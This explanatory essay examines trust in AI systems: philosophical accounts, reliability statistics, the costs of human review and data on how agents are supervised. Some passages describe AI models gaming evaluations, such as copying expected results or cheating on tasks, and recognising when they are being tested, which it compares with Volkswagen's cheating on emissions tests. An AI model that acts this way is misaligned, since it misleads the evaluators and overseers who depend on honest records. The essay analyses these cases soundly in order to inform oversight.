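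*Reflective trust* is the belief that something is trustworthy. Ferrario and his co-authors call something trustworthy if it has properties that are objective reasons to rely on it without control. The belief may be false. *Paradigmatic trust* combines this belief with the willingness to stop checking, but a person can have either one without the other. For example, two colleagues whose countries have fought a war may each conclude from experience that the other is trustworthy and still be unable to stop checking the other's work.

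One person can also trust the same system differently for different purposes. In another of their examples, Diana, a data scientist, helps to build an AI product for a client. She understands how it works, so she can have paradigmatic trust in its predictions. But she knows too little about the client's business to judge whether the product will serve the company's goals. If she also stops checking whether it does, she has only simple trust in it for that purpose. Ferrario and his co-authors suggest that many end users are in her position or a worse one, but they offer this as a psychological hypothesis, not a finding.

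They also separate two kinds of reason for trusting. A program's accuracy is evidence that it is trustworthy. The difficulty of checking it is a practical reason to trust it, since a user might need years of mathematics to assess the program herself. The distinction is useful because a user with an excellent practical reason to stop checking may still have no evidence that the program works. Ferrario and colleagues disagree with Taddeo about how much evidence is enough. Taddeo describes trustworthiness as a guarantee that the trusted party will act as expected without supervision. Ferrario and colleagues think the truster need only believe that reliance will be beneficial on balance, an idea they have since developed into a mathematical model. In 2025 Ferrario proposed treating trust as a measure of how efficiently people rely on something, a definition that again doesn't involve motives.

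#### The unquestioning attitude

Nguyen is more interested in the truster's state of mind. For him, trusting something to do a job means having an attitude of not questioning that it will. The truster immediately accepts that it will do the job and tends to dismiss doubts about whether she should accept this. People can have this attitude toward each other, but also toward ropes, phones and the ground.

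A novice climber and an experienced one both depend on a rope for their lives. The novice keeps testing it and telling herself that it will hold, even if she has read that modern ropes do not break in normal use. Nguyen says that she relies on the rope but does not yet fully trust it. One trainer has beginners jump off a wall repeatedly until falling bores them and they can give the climb their whole attention. Evidence is therefore not enough for trust in Nguyen's sense. It isn't necessary either, since Nguyen's toddler eats whatever his father hands him without having any reasons to trust him.

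On Nguyen's account, a person can question a thing in general and still trust it in each instance. A scientist who studies the failures of human memory still trusts her own if she acts on her memory of when her doctor's appointment is. By the same standard, a manager who audits a model every week still trusts it as long as she never questions an individual result.

Nguyen needs to explain betrayal because he accepts Baier's view that feeling betrayed is a sign of trust. He quotes people who felt betrayed by the ground after an earthquake, and notes that people say the same of a failing memory. On his account, people feel this way about things they had made part of how they think and act. A driver whose steering fails feels something sharper than annoyance at a collapsing bookshelf, because she had been using the car almost as she uses her own hands. Nguyen does not claim that she can morally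 criticise the car.

Nguyen attributes to Sanford Goldberg the reply that her anger is really aimed at the manufacturer. But people also speak of being betrayed by the ground, which nobody manufactured. And a climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope is thinking about years of wear, not the intentions of the company that made it. Someone might still say that this talk of betrayal is only metaphorical. Nguyen does not think competing intuitions can settle this, and he presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside the trust people have in each other.

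Viehoff doubts that the accounts can coexist so easily, because they classify the same cases differently. In a well-known example, the people of Königsberg relied on Immanuel Kant's daily walk because he was so punctual. If they stopped thinking about whether he would appear, then on Nguyen's account they trusted him, although he had promised them nothing. On Baier's or Hawley's account, they merely relied on him. Viehoff also cites Emma Gordon's examples of people who seem to trust someone while monitoring him, which are difficult cases for Nguyen's account.

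#### Distrust and obligation

Viehoff asks which concept of trust it would be best to have. He wants it to distinguish trust from reliance, explain how trust supports cooperation, make sense of how people feel when others let them down, and leave room for distrust. He finds that no concept is clearly best, as long as people know which one they are using. Problems arise if they apply the word "trust" to machines but keep expectations that only suit people, as Ryan and Pepijn Al fear.

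Viehoff weighs this fear against a drawback of the narrow concept. If a program is not the kind of thing people can trust, they cannot distrust it either. They can only decline to rely on it, and many people do not have that choice. For example, a patient may attend a clinic where a program reads every scan. If she says she distrusts the program, she expresses a complaint that its designers may notice. Viehoff is inclined to think this benefit outweighs the risk of misleading people, but admits that the question is partly empirical. The patient could also direct her distrust at the clinic or the manufacturer, as Ryan would prefer. If she can find out who they are, the narrow concept disadvantages her less than Viehoff suggests.

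Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, keep obligations but drop motives. They define trustworthiness as a strong enough disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they derive a machine's obligations from its function. That function depends partly on what the designers intended and partly on history. For example, people keep making knives because earlier knives cut things.

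Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. The program works exactly as its designers planned. An extension of Hawley's account might hold that a machine's commitments come from its design, and on that view the program has met them all. Simion and Kelp judge it untrustworthy because people keep making such programs to find tumours, and they hold that this kind of function overrides the design when the two conflict.

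Their account also gives a reason to include or omit items on the usual lists of what makes AI trustworthy. A credit-scoring program should be explainable, because someone who is refused a mortgage needs to know what to change. A complicated diagnostic program may not need to explain itself to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. But a program's obligations are more limited than a person's, because a program that breaks one is defective, and nobody can demand an apology or compensation from it. The account therefore sets a standard for machines but doesn't settle who is responsible when one fails to meet it.

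### A wrong diagnosis, described both ways

Suppose a woman with diabetes has her eyes photographed at a clinic that uses IDx-DR, a retinal screening system that works without a doctor's review. The system reports no disease, and nobody looks at the photographs. A year later she is losing her sight, and a specialist finds clear signs of disease in the original photographs.

According to Ryan and Pepijn Al, she relied on the device and could trust only the people behind it, so the device may have disappointed her but cannot have betrayed her. She should therefore ask whether the manufacturer hid any weaknesses, and whether the clinic used the device on the kind of patient the regulator had cleared it for. Everyone may have behaved properly, since a device with a known error rate will miss some patients even when nobody is at fault. In that case no one has betrayed her, although the clinic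 and the manufacturer may still owe her an explanation, and perhaps compensation.

Ferrario and colleagues hold that the clinic trusted the device if it was content to rely on it without further checks. One missed case does not show that the clinic was wrong to do so, because there can be good reasons to rely without checking on something that sometimes fails. For Simion and Kelp, the device's trustworthiness depends on how strongly it is disposed to find disease. If it often missed obvious cases, it would be untrustworthy even if it matched its specification exactly. Nguyen holds that people feel most betrayed by things they have built into their own activity, so the nurse who uses the device every day might feel more betrayed than the patient who encountered it once. If so, the feeling is a poor guide to who was harmed, and it does not identify anyone at fault.

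The two sides therefore differ over what counts as a complete explanation of the failure. For Ryan and Al, an inquiry that ends by blaming the device is incomplete, because nobody who can answer for what happened has been identified. On the wider accounts, it can be right to conclude that the device was untrustworthy, but a separate argument is needed to establish who is to blame. Philip Nickel offers such an argument in his account of medical AI, as Viehoff describes it. The clinic expects the device to serve its purpose and holds the designers responsible if it doesn't. In practice, the patient could end up complaining to the same people whichever account she accepts.

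The clinic also has to decide whether a doctor should now review every photograph that the device passes as healthy, or perhaps one in twenty. That decision should depend on how often the device misses disease, how much harm each missed case does, how many of those cases a doctor would catch, and what her time costs. These figures are the same whether the clinic says it trusts the device or relies on it. The choice of words may still affect how carefully the staff check, if they relax on hearing that a device is "trustworthy".

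## What a track record can and cannot justify

The clinic can estimate from past results how often its retinal device misses disease, but that estimate alone is not enough to decide whether to use the device. Relying on a system is justified when it does better than the best available alternative and the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose that 100 of the clinic's patients have the disease. If IDx-DR does as well as it did in its main trial, it will find about 87 of them. A specialist who detects 95 percent of the cases she sees will find only 47 or 48 if she works in a distant city and half the patients don't make the journey. The clinic does better with the device unless it can bring the specialist to the patients.

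Comparison with a weak alternative can make a system look good. DWP's fraud model did much better than random selection, which shows that it has some ability to identify fraud. But the department's best alternative may be a short list of rules or an experienced official's judgement, and a comparison with random selection doesn't show whether the model would do better than either.

A system can also beat every other way of doing a task and still be too dangerous to use, because people can usually choose not to do the task at all. The harm that errors cause matters as well as their number. A device that sends ten healthy people for an unnecessary examination may do less harm than one that sends home a single patient who then goes blind.

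### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s. They call it clinical prediction when a person combines the facts about a case in her head, and mechanical prediction when a fixed rule or statistical formula combines them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared the two on questions about human health and behaviour.

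Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical prediction did substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage even when the judges were more experienced. A formula usually takes little effort to apply once somebody has developed it, so there is reason to use it even when it is only as accurate as clinical prediction.

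These results are about combining facts, which people often have to gather first. If a formula uses the severity of a patient's symptoms, somebody still has to assess those symptoms. People may also know something that the formula leaves out. Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book started the debate, imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A hospital also cannot learn from an average over 136 studies whether its own formula outperforms its own doctors.

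Recent studies often compare experts working alone with experts who have a machine's help. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women in the German breast-screening programme. Two radiologists read each woman's scans. Some used software that labels many scans as normal and alerts a radiologist who passes a scan it rates as highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when using it, so they did not find the extra cancers by recalling more women.

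The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm. The comparison is good evidence for giving radiologists this software, but it does not justify letting the software read scans alone, since nobody in the study relied on it that way.

### Reliability without inspection

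Many of the formulas in Grove's studies were short enough for a person to work through by hand. Nobody can do that with a large machine-learning model, so believing its output needs a different justification. One candidate is reliabilism, a theory Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the process sometimes fails. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too.

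In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this theory to computer simulations and call their view computational reliabilism. A process is opaque to someone who cannot access, or cannot check, every step that would justify its result. Most scientific simulations are opaque to every human being because they involve too many steps. If researchers had to check each step before believing a result, they could believe almost none. Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time.

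Under traditional reliabilism, a person is justified in relying on a process if it is in fact reliable, even if nobody has ever tested it. This may fairly describe a child who trusts her eyesight, but a hospital has to choose a device without knowing in advance whether it is reliable. Durán and Formanek therefore also require researchers to have reasons to think that their methods for establishing reliability are themselves reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random. If the random-number generator is faulty, the results are worthless, however carefully the researchers wrote the rest of the simulation. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

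Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can build several models with different structures and check whether the results agree, which makes it less likely that a result is an accident of one model. They can also look at the history of successes and failures, and they can ask experts. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak evidence by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, and they consider verification and validation stronger. But they have no measure of how much each source adds.

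Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the approach from simulations to algorithms and calls it externalist, meaning that a belief can be justified by facts outside the believer's mind. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, doubt that the label fits. Someone who relies on a program because she knows it passed good tests has reasons of her own, which satisfies externalism's opponents too. This reading is more useful to an institution, which can act only on the evidence it has.

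Evidence can also come from argument between scientists. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Without looking inside the program, researchers outside the team that had used it warned that the drug increased herpes infections in certain patients, and the team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them.

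Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs have scientific value more often than not. This standard is far too low to justify relying on an algorithm. A cancer test that was right 51 percent of the time would meet it, and no hospital should use such a test if a better one exists. The threshold has to come from comparing the algorithm with the best alternative.

Durán and Pozzi raise two objections of their own. Suppose a cancer program usually agrees with oncologists but tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. Computational reliabilism still counts the program as reliable, and they ask whether doctors are entitled to go on relying on it. The second objection, which they call the "tyranny of the few", is that people rarely have all the relevant evidence, so the little they have carries too much weight. A hospital that knows only the accuracy figure in a product's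 brochure is in this position.

### Explanation as a ground for reliance

Transparency is the main rival to this approach. Its supporters hold that people can justifiably believe a system's output once they can see how the system produced it. Durán and Pozzi illustrate this with a method that measures how much each input influences a result. In their example, a program classifies a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he has $14,000 in capital gains. The classification is surprising because only 2.1 percent of people in the data with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. The method shows that his marital status, family relationship and education influenced the result most, rather than his country of origin.

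That answer is useful to someone who suspects discrimination. But it does not show that the man's income is low, because an explanation can correctly describe how a program reached a false conclusion.

Durán and Pozzi also point to a regress, because the explanation often comes from a second program, an explainer, and someone has to establish that it describes the first program accurately. A bank might choose an explainer that makes its lending look fair. Checking the explainer with a third program raises the same doubt about the third. Testing can stop the regress. For instance, someone can change the input that the explainer identifies as decisive and see whether the decision changes. But then people rely on the explainer because of its test results, which is the reliabilist's answer.

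The strongest case for explanations is that they can reveal a fault that tests missed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately trained a program to distinguish wolves from huskies using pictures in which all the wolves stood in snow. The program learned to detect snow. They showed 27 students ten of its answers, eight of them correct, and 10 students said they trusted the program. After seeing which parts of each picture had influenced it, only 3 did.

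Ferrario and Loi would reply that if developers use explanations to find and repair such a fault, users should rely on the repaired program's test results. This is right if the tests are varied enough. But if the developers had tested only pictures of wolves in snow, the program would have scored well, and the developers would have learned from the explanation that they needed to add pictures of wolves on grass to the tests. Explanations are therefore most valuable when the test cases leave something out, which is also when a good score is least informative.

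Ferrario and Loi also question the common claim that explanations build trust, using the case of a doctor who works with a finished program. If trusting a program means checking it less, then a doctor who studies an explanation before accepting a result is trusting the program less, because studying the explanation is a way of checking it. The explanation does not make the program more reliable, so it gives her no reason to stop checking.

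But it may make the doctor and the program more reliable together. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a program about a skin lesion. He hesitates to overrule it because on average it is more accurate than doctors with his experience. An explanation then shows that the program based its answer mainly on pixels far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. His patient can have more confidence in the pair because the doctor was not fully confident in the program.

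This argument is plausible, but Ferrario and Loi offer no experiment to support it, and it depends on doctors using explanations to catch more errors than they introduce. They suggest treating explainability as a stand-in for the reliability of doctor and program together, partly because data on how doctors perform with a program are hard to collect. The German screening study measured this performance for hundreds of thousands of women, and patients have less need of a stand-in where such results exist.

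### How much a clean record proves

When the reason for relying on a system is its record, the length of that record matters a great deal. Suppose that each case has the same probability *p* of failure, and that a failure in one case does not change the probability of failure in another. The probability that the system handles *n* cases without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Even a poor system can have a clean record by luck. To find out how poor it could be, statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which such luck would have a probability of only 5 percent:

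(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* independent cases without a failure is about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence.

| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Errors this would allow in ten million decisions |
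|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

A thousand cases without an error may be enough evidence for a hospital that sees a few hundred patients a year. For a system that makes ten million decisions, the same record is compatible with 30,000 errors. The system may make far fewer, or none, but a thousand cases are too few to show it.

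The 95 percent means that a system exactly at the limit would produce a clean record only one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system is better than the limit. If a buyer tests twenty products that each fail in 0.3 percent of cases, she should expect about one of them to get through a thousand cases without a failure. A company that tests many versions of its product and publishes only the best result will make its product look more reliable than it is.

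The same mathematics partly answers Durán and Pozzi's question about the patient whose cancer the program missed. One failure in a thousand cases raises the upper limit from 0.3 to about 0.47 percent. To bring it back to 0.3 percent, the program would have to handle nearly 600 more cases without another failure. Statistically, then, a single miss is a setback but not a reason to abandon the program. It is much more serious if doctors find that the program misses every tumour of that kind, because then the failures are not independent and it will almost certainly miss the next one too.

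### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers often require that the most dangerous failures of an aircraft's systems happen no more than once in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 342 years. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to accumulate that many hours.

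Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this problem. Developers can repair faults as they find them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but extrapolating to such low rates still requires too much testing. They can also run several separately written programs together and assume that the programs will rarely fail at the same time, but confirming that assumption at such low failure rates would also take far more testing than anyone can carry out.

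In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They considered someone who starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible. After seeing a system run for *T* hours without a failure, she should give it a probability of *T*/(*T* + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without one. If it has run for a year without failing, she should therefore give it only an even chance of getting through the next year. To be 99.9 percent sure that it will get through a ten-hour flight, she would need to have seen it run for 9,990 hours without a failure, which is more than a year.

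She could be more confident if she had started with good reasons to think the system reliable, such as a mathematical proof that part of the software is correct. Littlewood and Strigini agree but point out that her reasons would have to be extremely strong to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Evidence about how carefully a team worked, or how well its earlier products performed, is hard to turn into a failure rate that low. Aviation regulators approve critical software on evidence of how engineers designed and checked it, without asking for a measured failure rate.

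Prior knowledge can also affect a single decision. In *Prior to Trust*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero imagine two people who know that a program has done well in tests at recognising wolves. The program labels a picture of a husky as a wolf. One person accepts the label, but the other, a dog trainer, recognises the husky and rejects the label. Petrolo and colleagues compare the first kind of trust, which depends only on test results, to frequentist statistics, and the second, which also draws on what a person already believes, to Bayesian statistics. The dog trainer need not think less of the program in general, because its record allowed for occasional mistakes. But most people who rely on a program lack such knowledge and have only its record to go on.

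Driving is a less extreme case than flying. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans die in road accidents at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did cause some deaths, estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

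Large commercial fleets can now drive the smaller distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, announced in July 2025 that its cars had covered 100 million miles without a human driver. Injuries are also far more common than deaths, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so under four million miles without an injury would be enough for that comparison. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, and developers keep changing the software while the miles add up. A record that covers several versions is evidence about the current one only if the changes did not introduce new faults.

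### When a good record misleads

A longer record does not help if its cases differ from those the system will face, because the rule of three assumes that future cases will be like past ones. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known example of what can happen when a hospital adopts a model tested elsewhere. It gives patients a score meant to warn staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

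In a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, as Hanhart and Zohar report. At the threshold Wong's team examined, the model raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients but still missed most of those with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

The drop may have occurred because the Michigan patients differed from those the developer used, or because the two tests defined sepsis or timed its onset differently. Either way, a hospital that relied on the developer's figures would have been misled. Hanhart and Zohar note that programs that detect diabetic eye disease have reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97 in ordinary clinics, so a model can still perform well outside the laboratory. But a clinic can find out whether a model works well there only by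 testing it on its own patients.

Whoever keeps the record also has to decide what counts as a success. This is hard even in medicine, because the answers treated as correct in tests are often the judgements of experts who disagree with one another. It is even harder when a system can get a good score without doing the work. For instance, an AI model asked to write a program may find the file that contains the expected results and copy them.

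METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sums up a model's ability as a time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In June 2026 METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how METR counted the model's cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

A model's success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model honestly completes 60 tasks out of 100, fails 20 and cheats on the other 20. Its success rate is 80 percent if cheating counts as success, 60 percent if it counts as failure and 75 percent if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. A company that wants the work done should use 60 percent, because copied answers are useless to it. Measuring what the model is capable of is harder, since a model that cheated on a task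 might also have been able to do it honestly. No single figure serves both purposes, and someone who sees only one figure may not know that cheating affected it.

A long, representative and honestly scored record can still mislead if the system behaves differently during tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to do this. The software recognised laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

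Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when tested, and a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in real use. The rule of three cannot show whether it does, because every case in the record comes from a test.

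The evidence has to come from ordinary use instead, such as checks on a sample of real decisions. Volkswagen's deception came to light this way when researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on public roads. Two Volkswagens produced far more nitrogen oxides there than they had in the laboratory.

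## What it costs to check every decision

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen's deception needed to test only a few cars. An organisation that has a person check each of its system's decisions must pay for every check, including the great majority that find nothing wrong. Whether this is worth the money depends on how often the system errs, what an error costs and how many errors the reviewer catches.

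### When a review pays for itself

Suppose that a system gets a proportion *p* of its decisions wrong and that each error costs *L*. If a reviewer catches a share *s* of the errors, she prevents an average loss of *p* × *s* × *L* per decision. Her time costs *c*. She will also change some decisions that were right. If she does this to a proportion *f* of them, at a cost of *K* each, her own mistakes cost an average of (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*. Reviewing a decision therefore pays when

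*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*

In a hypothetical office, an automated system handles small claims. It errs 1 percent of the time, and each error costs £500. A reviewer checks every decision, which costs £2 of her time. She catches 60 percent of the errors but wrongly changes 2 percent of the correct decisions, and each wrong change costs £50. On average, she prevents a loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × £500, or £3.00, per decision. Her review costs £2 plus 0.99 × 0.02 × £50, or £2.99, so the office gains a penny per decision.

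In a thousand decisions, the system makes ten errors. The reviewer corrects six of them and misses four, but she also changes about 20 correct decisions to wrong ones, leaving about 24 wrong decisions instead of ten. The review still breaks even because each error she removes costs ten times as much as one she introduces. A manager would conclude that the review does harm if he counted only errors, and would overvalue it if he counted only her corrections.

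If she catches only 40 percent of the errors, she prevents a loss of £2.00. The cost is still £2.99, so the office loses 99 pence on every decision she reviews. Changes in the error rate matter just as much:

| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Loss prevented per decision | Cost per decision | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | £3.00 | £2.99 | £0.01 |
| 1% | 40% | £2.00 | £2.99 | −£0.99 |
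| 0.5% | 60% | £1.50 | £3.00 | −£1.50 |
| 5% | 60% | £15.00 | £2.95 | £12.05 |

Reviewing every decision becomes harder to justify as the system improves. At an error rate of 1 percent, the office spends about £500 for each error its reviewer catches. At 0.1 percent it spends about £5,000, because she has to read ten times as many files to find one. A hospital might pay that much to prevent a death, but an office would not pay it to catch a £500 error.

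Few organisations know all these numbers. DWP estimates that fraud in benefit advances is between nothing and £60 million a year. If its model handles about a million requests a year, as Big Brother Watch reports, fraud averages at most £60 per request. A reviewer who caught 60 percent of it might save anywhere from nothing to £36 per request, so the department can't tell from these figures whether going back to seeing every claimant would save more than it costs.

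Review can also have benefits that the formula leaves out, such as what the organisation learns from errors. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, accepts that a bank may need a human checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. But he thinks the bank should be able to explain what risk the checkpoint controls. That is reasonable, since otherwise an organisation could cite accountability to justify any review that catches nothing.

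### Volume and speed

Now suppose the office handles a million decisions a day and each review takes two minutes. The reviews take about 33,300 hours a day in total. If a reviewer can do six hours a day, the office needs about 5,600 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and sickness. At £2 per decision, they cost £2 million a day. They prevent £3 million in losses and cause £990,000 in new ones, so the office is £10,000 a day better off after paying them. If they catch 40 percent of the errors instead of 60, it is £990,000 a day worse off.

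If the office hires slightly too few reviewers, the delay keeps growing. With 5,000 reviewers, it gets through 900,000 decisions a day and adds 100,000 to the backlog. After a month the backlog is three million, and a new claim waits more than three days. To stop the backlog from growing, the office has to hire more people, let some decisions through unreviewed or make the reviews shorter.

Shorter reviews can be as good value as longer ones. Suppose that a one-minute review costs £1 and catches 40 percent of the errors, with no more wrong corrections than before. It prevents a loss of £2.00 and costs £1.99 including the wrong corrections, so the office does as well as it did with two-minute reviews and needs half the staff. But reviews can only be shortened so far. People read roughly four words a second, so a reviewer who has ten seconds can read about 40 words of a file.

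Some decisions leave no time for a person to check them. A bank has a second or two to approve a card payment while the customer stands at the till. If it held the payment for someone to review, the customer would have left the shop by the time the review was done. *c* should therefore include the loss from delay as well as the reviewer's wages. When DWP's model flags a benefit claimant's request, the claimant typically waits an extra day, which is unpleasant, but the payment is still worth having. Where delay destroys most of a decision's value, as with emergency braking, people can't review each decision, however much is spent on reviewers.

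### Code that nobody has time to read

Software companies already have more work to review than their reviewers can handle. Programmers submit changes to a company's code as "pull requests", which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges them into its product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to review.

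The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while humans still approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

These percentages don't show that the amount of careful review increased. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. The number with a human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, and the number that went through with no human review rose about ninefold, from roughly 11 to 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, so each person's capacity had barely changed.

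Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, covering 84 percent of pull requests by the end, up from about 19 percent. The company kept merging about the same share of pull requests and did not later have to reverse a larger share of them. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures miss many defects and hard-to-maintain code. The engineers' target was the number of merged pull requests, so a manager who watched only that figure would have seen the gain but missed the change in how people reviewed the code.

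The human reviews that remained also took longer. After the target was set, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge or rejection than others of similar size by the same programmers. The labelled changes may have been more complicated, so AI is not necessarily the cause. The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers.

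### What oversight adds to the bill

Human time can account for most of the running costs of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* attributes 70 to 75 percent of the costs that rise with use for a bank's customer service agent to human oversight, and only 20 to 25 percent to fees for the AI model. These figures exclude the fixed costs of maintaining the agent. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on such projects, does not explain how it arrived at them.

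That share is high even though people review only a minority of cases. For agents that sign up new bank customers, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20 percent of runs. If the same proportion applied to the customer-service agent, and oversight costs rose in proportion to the number of reviews, checking every run would multiply the agent's variable costs by roughly four to eight. McKinsey estimates that agents can cut the total cost of signing up a customer from $50–$150 to $10–$30, with people still overseeing the work. Reviewing every run could therefore use up much of the saving.

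### What approval rates show

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands without reading them, although it accepts that most commands are probably safe and routine.

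A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review. The reviewer in the small-claims office, who catches 60 percent of errors, approves about 97 percent of the decisions she sees because nearly all of them are correct. Checking whether reviewers are paying attention requires knowing which decisions were wrong.

Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6 percent of the time. Developers may do better on their own projects, since the testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support a switch from human approval to automated checks. But if the reviewer in the small-claims office caught only 13.6 percent of errors, each review would prevent a loss of 68 pence and cost £2.99. Her reviews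 would save more than they cost only if the system were wrong more than 4 percent of the time.

Many users have decided that approving each command isn't worth the effort. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

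The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have changed from gates to switches, so the agent carries on if they fail to notice a problem. Anthropic classifies 17 percent of the interruptions as caused by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, so not every interruption is a sign of vigilance.

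People are also less involved when the work is harder. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. One possible reason, according to Anthropic, is that complex tasks take more steps, so approving each one is less practical. If so, the number of decisions limits checking within a single task as well as across an organisation, and people may be reviewing least on the tasks where they would find the most errors.

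### An insurer's 1.2 seconds

An organisation can cut the time spent on review almost to nothing by reviewing in name only. Many American states require a health insurer to have a doctor on its staff review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. At the insurer Cigna, a program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments, and doctors signed off the resulting rejections in batches. They rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Cigna's internal records, which the American newsroom ProPublica obtained in an investigation with The Capitol Forum. The doctors spent about 100 hours in total, compared with the roughly 10,000 hours they would have needed to spend two minutes on each claim.

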